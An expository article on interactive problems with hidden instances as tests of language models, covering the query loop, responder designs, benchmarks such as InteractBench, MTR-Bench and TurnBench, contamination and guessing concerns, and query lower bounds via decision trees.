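# Interactive problems with hidden instances as a test of language models

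## What an interactive problem is

An interactive problem is a task in which the data needed to solve it are hidden from the solver. The solver must send queries to get the data and decide when it knows enough to answer. Guessing games and programming contests have long used this format, and researchers now use it to test large language models. Most benchmarks for these models still provide all the necessary information at the start.

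*Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a very small example. A program secretly picks a whole number from 1 to 4. The rules allow three kinds of yes-or-no question: "Is it odd?", "Is it more than 2?" and "Is it n?", where the model chooses n. It asks one question per turn and submits its answer when it is ready.

Suppose the number is 3. The model asks whether it is odd, and the program replies yes, which leaves 1 and 3. The model asks whether it is greater than 2, and the program again replies yes, which leaves only 3. To check, the model asks whether the number equals 3, gets a third yes, and submits 3, so the run succeeds. The third question was unnecessary because the first two replies had already identified the number, but the rules allow it.

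The hidden instance is the particular object, rule or state that the model has to discover, which in this run is the number 3. The responder is the program that holds the hidden instance and replies to queries. Contest programmers call it an "interactor" or "judge", and other authors call it an "oracle". The protocol is the set of rules for the format of queries, replies and final answers, and for when a run ends. In this game the model must put each query and its final answer between fixed tags, and a message that fits no permitted pattern ends the run at once as a format error. The transcript is the full record of queries and replies. A query budget caps the number of queries or turns, and the step count is the number the model used, excluding any reasoning in between. The step count here is three, but it would be four in the loop of Fan and colleagues, which also counts the turn that submits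 the answer.

A static question gives all its data at the start and asks for one answer. A static version of this game would be trivial, because it would give the number, 3, and then ask for it. The game's only difficulty is getting the data. Larger problems usually still require some work after the solver has the data.

### The general loop

Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *InteractBench*, a collection of 322 interactive problems from programming contests, write the same loop in general form. A solver $S$ faces a responder $J$, which holds a hidden test case $x$. The protocol is $\Pi$, the budget is $B$, and $\tau$ is the transcript. In round $t$ three things happen:

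$$q_t = S_{\text{qry}}(\tau_{<t}), \qquad r_t = J(x, \tau_{<t}, q_t), \qquad \tau_t = \tau_{<t} \circ (q_t, r_t)$$

In round $t$, the solver produces a query $q_t$ from the transcript so far. The responder produces a reply $r_t$ from the hidden test case, the transcript and the query. The query and reply are added to the end of the transcript. After the last round, the solver produces an answer $a = S_{\text{out}}(\tau)$ from the complete transcript $\tau$.

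The hidden test case $x$ is an input to the responder $J$ but not to the solver $S$, so the solver can learn about it only through the responder's replies. The responder also takes the earlier transcript as input, which allows it to choose the hidden instance during the interaction.

The evaluator accepts a run if and only if it meets three conditions:

- the transcript obeys the protocol;
- the number of queries, counted as the protocol prescribes, is at most $B$;
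- the answer $a$ is correct for $x$.

A solver that finds the right number with one query too many therefore fails just as surely as one that finds the wrong number.

None of the three conditions requires the replies to determine the answer, so a lucky guess passes. In the four-number game, a blind guess succeeds a quarter of the time. Designers mostly deal with this by making the set of possible instances large. In *MTR-Bench*, a set of 40 interactive tasks, Li, Bao and colleagues (2025) calculate that a blind guess at a four-letter word succeeds about twice in a million tries. A few contest problems also require the replies to rule out every other answer. In one from the 2025 Rocky Mountain regional contest, which Li and colleagues include in InteractBench, the solver must identify the strongest few of up to 15,000 applicants from pairwise matches. The judge rejects even the correct set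 if the matches played would also allow a different one.

Having many possible answers doesn't prevent guessing if general knowledge makes some of them much more likely than others. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines MediQ, a medical test in which the model is supposed to question a patient. A model with 30 billion parameters got roughly 60–70% of the cases right from the incomplete opening description alone. MediQ has the form of an interactive problem, but most of its cases can be answered without the withheld information.

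### What remains possible

The feasible set contains the hidden instances that are still consistent with the transcript after each reply. In the sample run, it began as {1, 2, 3, 4}, shrank to {1, 3} and then to {3}, and did not change after the wasted third query.

For problems that consist of variables and constraints, Huang and colleagues define the feasible space as the set of complete assignments of values that satisfy the constraints and agree with the values already known. The answer counts as known once every assignment in that space gives the same answer. If the only clue to a mystery animal is that it can swim, penguin and dolphin both remain possible, so the answer is not yet known. Under this definition, the solver can stop while many instances are still feasible, as long as they all lead to the same answer.

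Decision theorists have an older description of the same situation, the partially observable Markov decision process. *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (2025) lists its parts: a state that the agent cannot see, a set of actions, a set of observations, and rules for how actions change the state, what the agent observes, and what reward it earns. Because the agent cannot see the state, it keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and revises it by Bayes' rule after every observation.

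In the hidden-number game, the state is the number, the actions are the queries and the final answer, and the observations are the yes-or-no replies. If all four numbers are equally likely at the start, each has probability 1/4. The reply "odd" has probability 1 if the number is 1 or 3 and probability 0 otherwise, so Bayes' rule raises the probability of 1 and 3 to 1/2 each and lowers that of the even numbers to 0. With truthful replies, a fixed number and equal starting probabilities, Bayesian updating is the same as crossing out candidates and dividing the probability equally among the rest. The feasible set is then the set of numbers with probability above zero.

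*On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) measures how good an agent's belief is by the probability it assigns to the true state. In the sample run, this probability goes from 1/4 to 1/2 to 1, and stays at 1. The paper also divides an agent's activity into choosing actions and tracking beliefs. A model can fail at the first by asking a useless question, or at the second by asking a good question and then not ruling out what the reply excludes.

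A language model does not normally write down a table of probabilities, and in larger problems the table would be too big to write. *SeekerGym* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asks models to discover the passages of an unseen document by sending search queries. Its average Wikipedia article has 46 passages, which gives about 70 trillion combinations of found and unfound passages. Instead of a table, *SeekerGym* represents the belief as text containing the passages retrieved so far and, in some versions, the queries that retrieved them.

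### The same problem with and without its data

In one problem from the contest site Codeforces, the solver must find the position of the k-th zero from the left in a hidden array of zeros and ones.

The static version is a beginner's programming exercise in which the program reads the whole array, counts zeros from the left and stops at the k-th.

In the interactive version, the program is given only the length of the array and the value of k. It can query the sum of the elements between any two positions. Luogu's *CF1520F1 Guess the K-th Zero (Easy version)*, a copy of the problem on a Chinese practice site, allows up to 200,000 positions and at most 20 queries, not counting the final answer. That is too few queries to search a large array one position at a time.

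The sum of the first m elements also gives the number of zeros among them, and this number never decreases as m grows. The solver can therefore ask about the first half, check whether it contains at least k zeros, discard the half that cannot hold the answer, and repeat. This is binary search, which is also the solution in the USACO Guide, a training site for computing olympiads. It needs at most 18 queries for 200,000 positions.

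The problem statement's own sample hides the array 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 and asks for the second zero. Binary search takes three queries:

| Query | Reply | Arrays still feasible | Possible positions of the second zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before any query) | – | 57 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| sum of positions 1 to 3 | 2 | 21 | 4, 5, 6 |
| sum of positions 1 to 5 | 3 | 12 | 4, 5 |
| sum of positions 1 to 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 |

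The search ends with six arrays still feasible. They differ in the position of the first zero and the value in position 6, but all six have their second zero in position 5, so the solver does not need to narrow them down further.

Both versions have the same correct answer, and the same checker could mark them. The interactive version also requires a method for finding out the necessary information with few queries, which makes it measurably harder. When Li and colleagues revealed the hidden data in 150 InteractBench problems, every model they tried solved more of them.

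### Writing the program or choosing the queries

Two quite different tests go by the name of interactive problem solving. In terms of the loop above, they differ in what $S$ is.

In InteractBench, $S$ is a computer program that the model writes once, after reading the problem statement. The test software then compiles the program and runs it against the responder on hidden test cases, up to 100 for a typical task. The program sends the queries and reads the replies, so the model never sees a reply.

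In MTR-Bench and in the games of Fan and colleagues, $S$ is the model itself. It reads the rules, then repeatedly sends a query and reads the reply, with the history in its context.

The first design is the more demanding test of planning. The program must contain a suitable next query for every possible transcript and work for every hidden test case, so the model has to settle the whole strategy before the first reply arrives. Planning failures are then visible in the code. One InteractBench problem describes a game of up to 20 levels with a choice of left or right at each, and allows 300,000 trial runs for learning how many coins each route yields. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a program that tries every route. Twenty levels give 1,048,576 routes from a single starting point, so the problem statement was enough to predict that the program would exceed the limit. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model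 from OpenAI, made a more basic mistake on another problem. Its program first tried to read a list of connections that the responder never sends, and waited for it until it ran out of time.

This design cannot show how the model behaves in the middle of a search. Once the code is correct, the program keeps track of earlier results and continues the search, so the model does not have to do either.

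When the model chooses each query, the problem also tests whether it keeps track of what it has asked and learned. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025) includes a run in which a model had ten guesses at a hidden eight-letter word. It guessed ARCANELY on its fourth turn, repeated it for the remaining six, and gave it as its final answer. Because the hidden word never changed, repeating a guess could not shrink the set of feasible words, so the last six guesses added no information. A score would record only that the run failed, but the transcript also shows that the model stopped searching after its fourth guess.

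A successful run of this kind is weaker evidence of planning, however, because a model can do well by choosing a sensible question each time without planning ahead. It can also get lucky on a single hidden instance, so Li and colleagues generate 30 instances of each MTR-Bench task at each of three difficulty levels.

*AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how the two designs compare on the same games. It used 16 one-player text games, including a number-guessing game. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a small Google model, earned an average reward of 0.673 when it chose each move itself, while a Python program it wrote earned 0.870. The much larger GPT-5.2 earned 0.844 when it chose its own moves with a high reasoning setting.

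The comparison shows that a score from one design does little to predict a score from the other, even for the same model and the same game. It does not support the conclusion that models plan better than they play. The program went through about 89 rounds of revision on average, with the game reporting illegal moves and rewards, whereas an InteractBench program is not revised this way. Some of the 16 games, such as the fifteen puzzle, hide nothing. GPT-5.2 also beat the program in five games, lost to it in three and tied it in eight.

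### From parlour games to language-model tests

The format is much older than computers. In Twenty Questions, one player thinks of an object and the other has twenty yes-or-no questions to identify it. In Mastermind, a board game of the 1970s, one player hides a row of coloured pegs and the other tries to guess it. After each guess, the first player says how many pegs are the right colour in the right place and how many are the right colour in the wrong place. Each game has a hidden instance, a protocol and a budget, and a person is the responder.

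Programming contests replaced the person with a program. The USACO Guide lists examples from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school pupils, including Cave (2013), which has a stated query limit, and Scales (2015), which has a hidden one. Interactive problems were rare elsewhere. Around 2015, a Codeforces user, PrinceOfPersia, wrote that they appeared mostly in olympiads and regretted that Codeforces contests did not allow them.

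That changed in June 2016, when MikeMirzayanov, the founder of Codeforces, posted a short guide for participants. Its worked example is a larger version of the hidden-number game. The program must find an integer from 1 to 1,000,000 using at most 25 queries, and each reply indicates whether the hidden number is less than the query. The guide appeared on the day of a contest that included an interactive problem, and several commenters complained about the short notice. One asked whether the judge fixes the number beforehand or may change it during the run as long as its earlier replies stay true, which the example had not specified.

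Tests of language models have drawn on both traditions. *BED-LLM* (2025) has models play Twenty Questions and keeps the old rule that a direct guess ("Is it a penguin?") counts as one of the twenty. *From Passive to Active Reasoning* (2025) argued for such tests in general. It distinguishes passive reasoning, where a model works from complete information, from active reasoning, where it must seek out what is missing. It reports that leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, did far worse than people at active reasoning. Of the 40 MTR-Bench tasks, 32 come from Codeforces problems and the other eight from New York Times puzzles.

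Contest programming benchmarks were slower to include interactive problems, partly because each problem needs its own working responder. Li and colleagues count 17 interactive problems among the 408 in CodeElo and 21 among the 584 in LiveCodeBench Pro, two earlier benchmarks, while InteractBench contains only interactive problems.

Interactive problems are appealing partly because they are harder to memorise. Fan and colleagues point out that a model cannot have seen a fixed pair of prompt and answer in training, since the test software generates the hidden instance and the replies depend on the model's queries. The strategy is less well protected. The binary search for the k-th zero, for example, is easy to look up, and a model may well have seen it in training. When Li and colleagues sorted the InteractBench problems by year of release, they found no sudden fall in scores on newer ones.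 This is somewhat reassuring, but familiarity could still have a gradual effect.

### Chat tests and coding agents

In an interactive problem, the reply $r_t$ depends on the model's query $q_t$, and a bad query returns less information. Many tests of language models run over several turns without meeting this condition. In most multi-turn chat tests, the user supplies new material and the model responds to it. Laban and colleagues, in an experiment that Huang and colleagues contrast with their own, split complete instructions into pieces and gave them to models over successive turns. The models did worse than when they received the whole instruction at once, which is a real weakness, but each new piece arrived whether or not the model asked for it.

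QuestBench, another test that Huang and colleagues discuss, is a more borderline case. Each of its problems lacks exactly one fact, and the model must say which. The model chooses the question, but the exchange ends after one question, so the model never has to build on a reply or decide whether to continue.

Coding agents are easier to confuse with interactive solvers because they also act, read a result and act again, editing a program, running the tests and repairing what failed. But the feedback they get is about their own attempt, whereas a reply in an interactive problem is about the hidden instance. Li and colleagues tested repair on InteractBench by returning the execution feedback to the model after each failed program. GPT-5.2 solved 67.7% of the problems after five rounds, compared with 70.5% in five independent attempts without feedback. The repairs removed many compilation and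 format errors, but wrong answers made up about 60% of the remaining failures in both the first and fifth rounds.

The boundary between interactive problems and other tasks is not perfectly sharp. An agent that hunts for a bug in unfamiliar code by running small experiments is also querying something hidden. But nobody has specified which bugs are possible, what counts as one query or how many queries the agent may use, so we can't compute a feasible set or enforce a query budget.

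## The hidden instance and the responder that answers for it

What a test hides and what gives the replies both affect the score. The four-number game hides one item from a short list, and a few lines of code can give the replies. Other tests hide a rule, a network, a document or the controls of a maze, and some of them need a language model to give the replies.

### What can be hidden

The simplest hidden instance is one item from a list, as in Twenty Questions. MT-InfoSeek, a test suite by Huang and colleagues, includes a version of the game with 405 targets, such as animals, places and foods. Its other domains mostly hide the values of variables and show the solver the rules that connect them. In the gene-regulation problems, for example, the solver knows which genes switch others on or off and has to ask for the starting states that determine where the network settles.

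Other tests hide the rules themselves. *TurnBench-MS* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the board game Turing Machine, in which the player must find a three-digit code using the digits 1 to 5. Each of four to six "verifiers" has one secret rule about the code, taken from a known list of two to nine rules. In each round the model proposes a code, tests it on up to three verifiers and gets PASS or FAIL from each. It then submits a final answer or starts another round.

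Suppose one verifier compares the yellow digit with the purple digit. Its rule could be that yellow is smaller than, equal to or larger than purple, and the secret rule is that they are equal. The model proposes blue 2, yellow 4, purple 3, and the verifier returns FAIL. This excludes "yellow is larger", because the code would have passed under that rule. A second proposal with yellow 3 and purple 3 passes, so the rule must be equality, which leaves 25 of the 125 possible codes. The final code must satisfy every verifier's secret rule.

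Many contest problems hide a structure. Li and colleagues label 88 of the 322 InteractBench problems as graph problems, where a query might return the distance between two points or whether they are connected. They label 76, including some of the graph problems, as data-structure problems, where the solver often has to rebuild a hidden ordering or grouping from comparisons. The 474 games of Fan and colleagues hide sets, sequences, trees and graphs.

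The hidden instance can also be a text. SPLAT, an earlier benchmark, has models look for clues to a story written in advance. *Query Your Way Out* (Cheng, Yang and Xu, 2026) hides the title of a Wikipedia article and gives the article to the responder, which consults it to judge the model's multiple-choice questions. The paper's Active Probing Benchmark has 960 such titles from eight academic fields, including "Reticular dysgenesis", a rare inherited immune disease. The model has 15 rounds to identify the title.

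A test can also show the solver the whole scene but hide how it works. In a maze task from MTR-Bench, Li and colleagues ask the model to steer an agent to a given place without telling it what the controls do. In their password task, the hidden password changes by a set rule after every wrong guess, so the model has to keep track of the changes. TurnBench has a harder mode, called Nightmare, in which the model queries one verifier but secretly gets the reply of another. The model has to work out which verifier is replying as well as what the rules are.

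### How the number of possibilities affects difficulty

Designers usually make a problem harder by enlarging the feasible set. In "Find the Impostors", an MTR-Bench task, the hidden instance is a row of people, some of whom may be impostors. In each query, the model names three people and is told whether most of them are impostors. Li and colleagues first tried rows of 6, 7 and 8 people for the easy, medium and hard levels. These rows allow at most 64, 128 and 256 arrangements. If scores differ too little between levels, they try other lengths, such as 6, 9 and 12, which allow up to 64, 512 and 4,096. Across the ten MTR-Bench tasks that hide fixed information, OpenAI's o3-mini solved 60% of the easy instances, 42% of the medium ones and 28% of the hard ones.

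Fan and colleagues set five levels for each game in much the same way, with longer sequences, deeper trees and larger graphs. As the search space grew from the lowest level to the highest, Gemini-3.1-pro fell from 81% to 68%, and Qwen3-max, the weaker model, fell about twice as far, from 59% to 32%.

Size is only a rough guide to difficulty, though. The search for the k-th zero needs at most 18 queries, despite starting with an astronomical number of feasible arrays. The kind of structure isn't a reliable guide either. In InteractBench, GPT-5.2 did worst on graph problems out of seven categories, solving 45% on the first attempt. But in the games of Fan and colleagues, sets were often harder than graphs. When the task was to find the most likely cause of an outcome, GPT-5.4 solved 24% of the set games and 48% of the matching graph games.

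TurnBench is useful here because its two modes have the same number of possible answers but different numbers of possible instances. Both modes have 125 possible codes, so a random guess is right about 0.8% of the time. Nightmare mode adds unknown wiring, and the five verifiers can be wired in 120 ways if the wiring is one-to-one.

| Solver | Classic mode | Nightmare mode |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 81.5% | 11.1% |
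| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 78.5% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.0% | 6.7% |
| People, on average | 96% | 94.2% |

The five participants had never played the game. They needed an average of 38 turns to win in Nightmare mode, compared with 20 in Classic, but they still nearly always won. The models' collapse is too large to be explained by the small sample of 45 Nightmare games. But these models date from the first half of 2025, and the exact figures are less certain than they appear, since the conference abstract of Zhang and colleagues gives the best Classic score as 84%.

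Cheng and colleagues make their puzzles hard by choosing obscure targets. They started from 6.4 million Wikipedia titles and had language models discard the familiar ones in stages. As a check, they counted how many other articles link to each title. The median was over 500 for titles rejected at the first stage and 16 for the final selection. In the last stage, a model picked the hardest few titles from each batch. By this measure, that stage added little, since the titles it rejected already had a median of 19.

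### Fixed, adaptive, random and cooperative responders

A fixed responder picks the hidden instance before the first query and then looks up each reply. An adaptive responder can put off the choice as long as its replies stay consistent with at least one instance.

Suppose the solver in the four-number game submits 3 without asking any questions. If a fixed responder chose its number at random, the guess is right a quarter of the time. An adaptive responder has not yet chosen a number, so it picks 1, 2 or 4 and the guess always fails.

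Suppose the solver begins by asking whether the number equals 3. A fixed responder says yes a quarter of the time, in which case the solver has its answer after one query. An adaptive responder says no, because that keeps three numbers possible instead of one, and a solver that keeps naming numbers will then need three queries in total. Asking whether the number is odd and then whether it is greater than 2 always takes two queries, since each reply halves the remaining numbers.

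| Plan | Fixed responder | Adaptive responder |
|---|---|---|
| Submit a guess at once | right one time in four | always wrong |
| Name numbers one at a time | 1 to 3 queries, 2.25 on average | 3 queries |
| Ask "odd?", then "greater than 2?" | 2 queries | 2 queries |

With a fixed responder, naming numbers takes only a quarter of a query more on average than the better plan and finishes sooner in one run out of four, so it would take many runs to see that it is worse. With an adaptive responder, a single run is enough. A correct answer is also more informative, because the responder would have switched to another number if any had still been possible.

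A Codeforces problem in InteractBench gives the responder still more freedom. The solver must find a number from 1 to n and submit all its queries at once. Each query is a list of candidates, and the responder reports whether the hidden number is in the first half of the list, in the second half, or absent. The responder may ignore one query, and it chooses both the number and the query to ignore after seeing all the queries. With n = 3, a query that lists 1 and 2 would separate all three numbers, but the responder could ignore it, so the solver needs two queries.

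The responder that Li and colleagues wrote for this problem tries ignoring each query in turn. It groups the numbers that would then receive identical replies and picks the largest group it finds. The solver passes only if that group contains a single number and the solver names it. The responder breaks ties by a fixed rule, so the test is repeatable. Elsewhere in InteractBench, the responder is adaptive only if the original problem statement allows it, because adapting would otherwise make the problem harder than the one set in the contest.

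Huang and colleagues compared three responders in MT-InfoSeek. Their problems leave several facts open, so the responder can choose which value to reveal, as long as it fits the rules and the target. The cooperative responder reveals the value that narrows down the answer most. The adversarial responder, a kind of adaptive responder, reveals the value that leaves the most possible answers open. Both look only one step ahead. The random responder draws from the values that fit and sometimes replies "not sure", so questioning it can take longer than questioning the adversarial responder, which must always give a value.

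Even against the adversarial responder, a model can be right by luck, because the target stays fixed during a run. For example, a model that blindly answers "true" to a true-or-false problem may be right. Huang and colleagues therefore also record final sufficiency, which is whether the replies obtained by the end of the run determine the answer, regardless of what the model answered.

In the logic problems, models did worse with the adversarial and random responders than with the cooperative one. To see whether their main results depended on the responder, Huang and colleagues reran the gene-regulation problems with four models. All four scored highest with the cooperative responder, but their final sufficiency still fell by 25 to 39 percentage points as the number of missing facts rose from one to four. With the random responder, it fell by 30 to 42 points.

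The opponent in MTR-Bench's two-player games also replies with random moves, and Li and colleagues report that models still struggled. At the hardest level, o3-mini won 59% of these games, about twice its score on the tasks with fixed hidden information. These wins are weak evidence of how it would do against an opponent that exploits mistakes.

All these responders give correct answers. Fan and colleagues also built one that gives a false answer to the second query and corrects it on the next turn, to test whether models can revise what they have inferred.

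### Programs and language models as responders

A program can compute a sum, compare two digits or check a row of impostors. It always gives the same reply to the same question, and anyone can inspect its code. But it can't easily answer a free-text question, such as whether an animal spends most of its life in water, so two MT-InfoSeek domains use a language model as the responder. In Twenty Questions, the model replies yes, no or pass. In the clinical cases, it decides whether the solver's question matches a finding on a diagnostic pathway and, if so, reveals that finding.

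To check these responders, Huang and colleagues put logged questions from Twenty Questions to the same responder three times, and all three replies agreed for 92–96% of the questions. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4 each agreed with Qwen3-30B on about 94% of 545 questions. A human annotator who labelled 300 questions without seeing the replies agreed with the models on 91–96% of them.

Most disagreements concerned borderline cases. Qwen3-30B said that Mount Rushmore is man-made, while the other two models and the annotator passed. Two models said that a T-Rex is not a living thing, perhaps because it is extinct, while the third model and the annotator said that it is.

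To test whether wrong replies caused the solvers' failures, Huang and colleagues audited 1,669 turns on which two stronger models had agreed on a definite yes or no. GPT-5-mini gave the same reply 99.9% of the time. Only one of the 111 runs contained an identifiable error, but the solver failed in 72% of runs, so wrong replies to clear questions can't explain many of the failures. The audit is weaker evidence about borderline questions, because it excluded every turn on which the two reference models disagreed or passed.

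The clinical responder makes more mistakes. In a manual check of 200 replies, it had clearly matched the question to the wrong finding in 7% of them. For example, it matched a question about the type of hair loss to an item about how long the hair loss had lasted. If such errors are independent, five questions have about a 30% chance of producing at least one. The error rate was 5% when GPT-5 asked the questions and 9% when Qwen3-30B did. Part of any gap between the two models could therefore come from the responder, although a wrong match can also give the solver a useful fact it never asked for.

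Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of changing the responder. In the main experiment, DeepSeek V3 gave the replies and was also one of the 13 models under test. They then tested seven of the models on all 960 puzzles with Claude Sonnet 4 as the responder. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.96, the value produced when two adjacent models out of seven swap places and the rest keep their ranks. Within individual fields, the correlation averaged 0.89.

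The scores changed more. Cheng and colleagues describe the change as a uniform lift, but DeepSeek R1 gained 1.4 points and Grok-4 gained 11.5. They explain that Grok-4 writes very long messages, about 1,930 characters per turn, and that DeepSeek V3 had trouble following its own instructions when reading them. If so, Grok-4's original score partly measured how well another model could read its questions. DeepSeek V3 also sometimes accepted a closely related attribute as the target, an error that would raise scores. The ranking changed little, but an absolute score from this benchmark means little unless one knows which model was replying.

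### Three ways to build the problems

A program's replies are consistent but can still be wrong. Li and colleagues needed a working responder for every InteractBench problem, but official judge programs are often unavailable. So they had language models write the missing ones and checked them against submissions with known official verdicts.

First, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro-Preview propose programs that generate hidden test cases, and GPT-5.2 selects one. The two models then propose responders. Each responder must correctly judge all 45 submissions in a test set: 15 that the official judge accepted, 15 that it rejected, and 15 that Li and colleagues made by slightly damaging existing programs. A damaged program might read a yes as a no, stop early and guess, or send one query more than allowed. If the responder fails, GPT-5.2 reviews the record of the run and gives feedback for another attempt.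 After three rounds, experienced contest programmers had to finish the remaining 31 problems, about one in ten.

One of those problems hides a row of numbers between 1 and 4. In each query, the solver names three positions and learns the area of the triangle whose side lengths are the numbers at those positions, or 0 if no such triangle exists. It must report the whole row, or report that the replies can never determine it. The draft responder treated any row of four or more numbers as identifiable if it contained a valid triangle. But the rows 1, 1, 1, 2 and 1, 1, 1, 4 both contain a valid triangle and give the same reply to every possible query. The draft would have rejected a solver that correctly reported that either row can't be determined.

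The experts replaced the assumption with a proper check and tested it on every possible row of up to nine numbers. Only 747 of the 262,144 rows of length nine are ambiguous, so randomly generated long rows would rarely have exposed the mistake. Finally, to check the whole benchmark, Li and colleagues submitted five model-written programs per problem to the official judges, where the sites allowed it, and compared the verdicts.

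Fan and colleagues invented new games instead. They crossed their four structures with three kinds of inference: deriving a conclusion from rules, finding a rule from examples, and finding the most likely cause of an outcome. GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 wrote more than 2,000 draft games to fit the resulting twelve categories. The models made too many errors when they programmed each game from scratch, so Fan and colleagues supplied shared code for reading messages, counting turns and checking answers. The models then wrote only the parts specific to each game and repaired them when tests failed.

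A difficulty filter then removed games that the three models solved more than 90% or less than 10% of the time, as well as games with suspicious differences between models, which left about 550. A final review, partly by hand, removed about 70 more that were ambiguous or otherwise unsuitable, leaving 474. The filter makes the benchmark good at separating models, but because of it, a score of 74% does not estimate what share of interactive games a model can solve in general.

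For MTR-Bench, Li and colleagues chose 40 existing puzzles and rewrote each by hand as a template with rules, a message format and sample exchanges. A generator fills in the template. For "Find the Impostors", it might produce the row 000011, where 0 marks an impostor. A monitor acts as the responder, checking the format of the model's message and then applying the rules. If the model asks about positions 1, 2 and 5, the monitor finds two impostors among the three and returns 1. It also ends the run when the model answers correctly or runs out of turns. This method takes more manual work per task, but each finished template can supply any number of new instances. MTR-Bench has 3,600 instances in all.

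All three projects tested models that they had also used to build their benchmarks. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro-Preview wrote responders for InteractBench and took its top two places. Claude 4.5 helped write and filter the games on which it came a close second. Li and colleagues used o3-mini to set the difficulty levels of MTR-Bench, and o3-mini then came first. These models are strong and might have ranked as high anyway, and the human submissions protect InteractBench from many shared misreadings. But a benchmark would be easier to trust if the models used to build it were not also tested on it.

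### Memorised answers and memorised strategies

A newly drawn hidden instance prevents a model from relying on memorized answers, though not on memorized strategies. TurnBench offers less protection against memorized answers because Zhang and colleagues took its 540 set-ups from the board game's official materials. Each set-up has one correct code, so a model could in principle have seen some of the codes. The scores suggest that recall played little part. A model that remembered the codes would not have needed to write out its reasoning, but GPT-4.1 won 5% of Classic games when it gave only its choices, compared with 63% when it wrote out its reasoning.

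Memorized strategies are a particular worry for InteractBench because its problems come from public contests and the model has to submit a program. A correct program memorized from the training data will work on every hidden instance.

To compare problems by release year, Li and colleagues averaged the scores on all problems released in or after each cut-off year. The averages changed only gradually for all six models they examined.

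A gradual decline in scores with release year is hard to interpret. Older problems have had longer to collect published solutions, which would produce such a decline, but so would a steady rise in contest difficulty. Telling the two causes apart would require old and new problems of equal difficulty.

Fan and colleagues reworded their games without changing the underlying problem, for example by turning the points of a graph into patients in a contact network. Claude-4.5 lost 1 to 4 percentage points, depending on the level, and Gemini-2.5-flash lost 6 to 8, so neither model was relying heavily on the original wording. But a model that has learned binary search may recognise that it applies in either version, so rewording cannot show whether a model is using a strategy it had already learned.

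Stored strategies undermine a claim that a model can invent a way to search, but they do much less harm to a test of whether it can carry out a search over many turns. The Active Probing Benchmark depends on memory. Cheng and colleagues chose Wikipedia because models train on it, and a model that has never encountered reticular dysgenesis is unlikely to name it.

### Guessing from prior knowledge

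A model can also do well on a fresh instance because some answers are more likely than others. The medical test MediQ has this weakness. Huang and colleagues found that, on its three parts, Qwen3-30B chose correctly in 69%, 60% and 58% of cases from the opening description alone, and in 91%, 88% and 86% with the full patient information. Asking questions could therefore raise this model's score by at most 22 to 28 percentage points.

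Huang and colleagues' remedy is to test every possible target of a problem with the same opening information. Suppose the model knows that an animal can swim, and that it must be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. The model does four runs, one for each animal. If it always answers "dolphin", it gets only one run in four right, however common dolphins are in its training data. Running all four also keeps the result from depending on which animal is picked. One question about gills identifies the shark, but the penguin takes three, about gills, eggs and feathers.

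The remedy works better when a problem has many targets. MT-InfoSeek's 370 clinical problems expand to 1,595 runs, about four per problem. Its 600 logic problems have only two runs each, one where the target statement is true and one where it is false, so a model that always answers "true" still scores 50%. Final sufficiency is the better measure for these problems because a lucky answer does not affect it. Each mathematics problem has only one run, but a numerical answer is usually harder to guess.

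A fully adaptive responder gives similar protection in one run, since it can always avoid the model's favourite guess while another answer remains possible. To do so, it has to know which answers still fit its replies. A program can work this out for a number, a row of impostors or a small logic problem. But nobody can list every story that fits a set of replies, so designers who hide a text have to choose one that a model is unlikely to guess.

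## The fewest queries that could suffice

The worked example in the Codeforces guide gives a program 25 queries to find a number from 1 to 1,000,000. Whether that limit is tight or generous depends on the smallest number of queries that could suffice. Simple arithmetic gives this minimum for some interactive problems. Others need a long computer search, and for many nobody knows it.

### Counting the possible transcripts

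Suppose each query has $b$ possible replies and the hidden instance is one of $N$, each with a different correct answer. One reply can take $b$ forms, two replies in a row $b^2$, and $q$ replies $b^q$. A solver with a settled strategy does the same thing whenever it receives the same replies, so after $q$ queries it can give at most $b^q$ different answers. To be right about every instance, it needs

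$$b^q \ge N, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q \ge \lceil \log_b N \rceil.$$

With fewer queries, at least two instances lead to the same transcript, and the solver gets one of them wrong.

The four-number game has $b = 2$ and $N = 4$, so it needs two queries. In the Codeforces example, 19 yes-or-no replies can distinguish only 524,288 numbers, while 20 can distinguish 1,048,576, so the minimum is 20. Binary search achieves this minimum, which is five queries below the limit of 25.

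The bound applies to a solver that must be certain of its answer. A solver can stop early and guess, but if all instances are equally likely, its chance of being right after $q$ queries is at most $b^q/N$. For the million numbers, that limit is 52% after 19 queries and 3% after 15.

If several instances share an answer, $N$ should count the distinct answers. In the sample search for the second zero, 57 arrays were possible but only five positions. The bound also does not account for which queries the protocol allows, so it can be very weak. In the full-size version of that problem, the sum of the whole array can take 200,001 values, so the bound is only one query. But no single sum determines the position of the k-th zero in a long array, and binary search needs up to 18 queries.

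### Strategies as decision trees

A complete strategy fixes the next query for every possible transcript, so one can draw it as a tree. In *A Simple Approximation Algorithm for Optimal Decision Tree*, Zhuo and Nagarajan (2025) define a tree in which each branching point carries a query, each branch a reply, and each leaf, or end point, one possible hidden instance. A run follows a single path from the top to a leaf. At any point on the path, the feasible set contains the instances still compatible with the replies so far. The depth $d(h)$ of the leaf for instance $h$ is the number of queries on the path to it.

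If $p(h)$ is the probability of instance $h$, a tree has two natural costs:

$$\text{worst case} = \max_h d(h), \qquad \text{average} = \sum_h p(h)\, d(h).$$

In the four-number game, asking "odd?" and then "greater than 2?" puts all four leaves at depth 2. Naming 1, 2 and 3 in turn puts them at depths 1, 2, 3 and 3, which average 2.25.

The worst case is the right reference for an adaptive responder, which could choose its answers to make the solver use as many queries as its strategy allows. The average suits a responder that picks an instance at random and keeps it fixed. The minimum for a single instance is useless as a reference because, for any hidden number, some strategy guesses it first.

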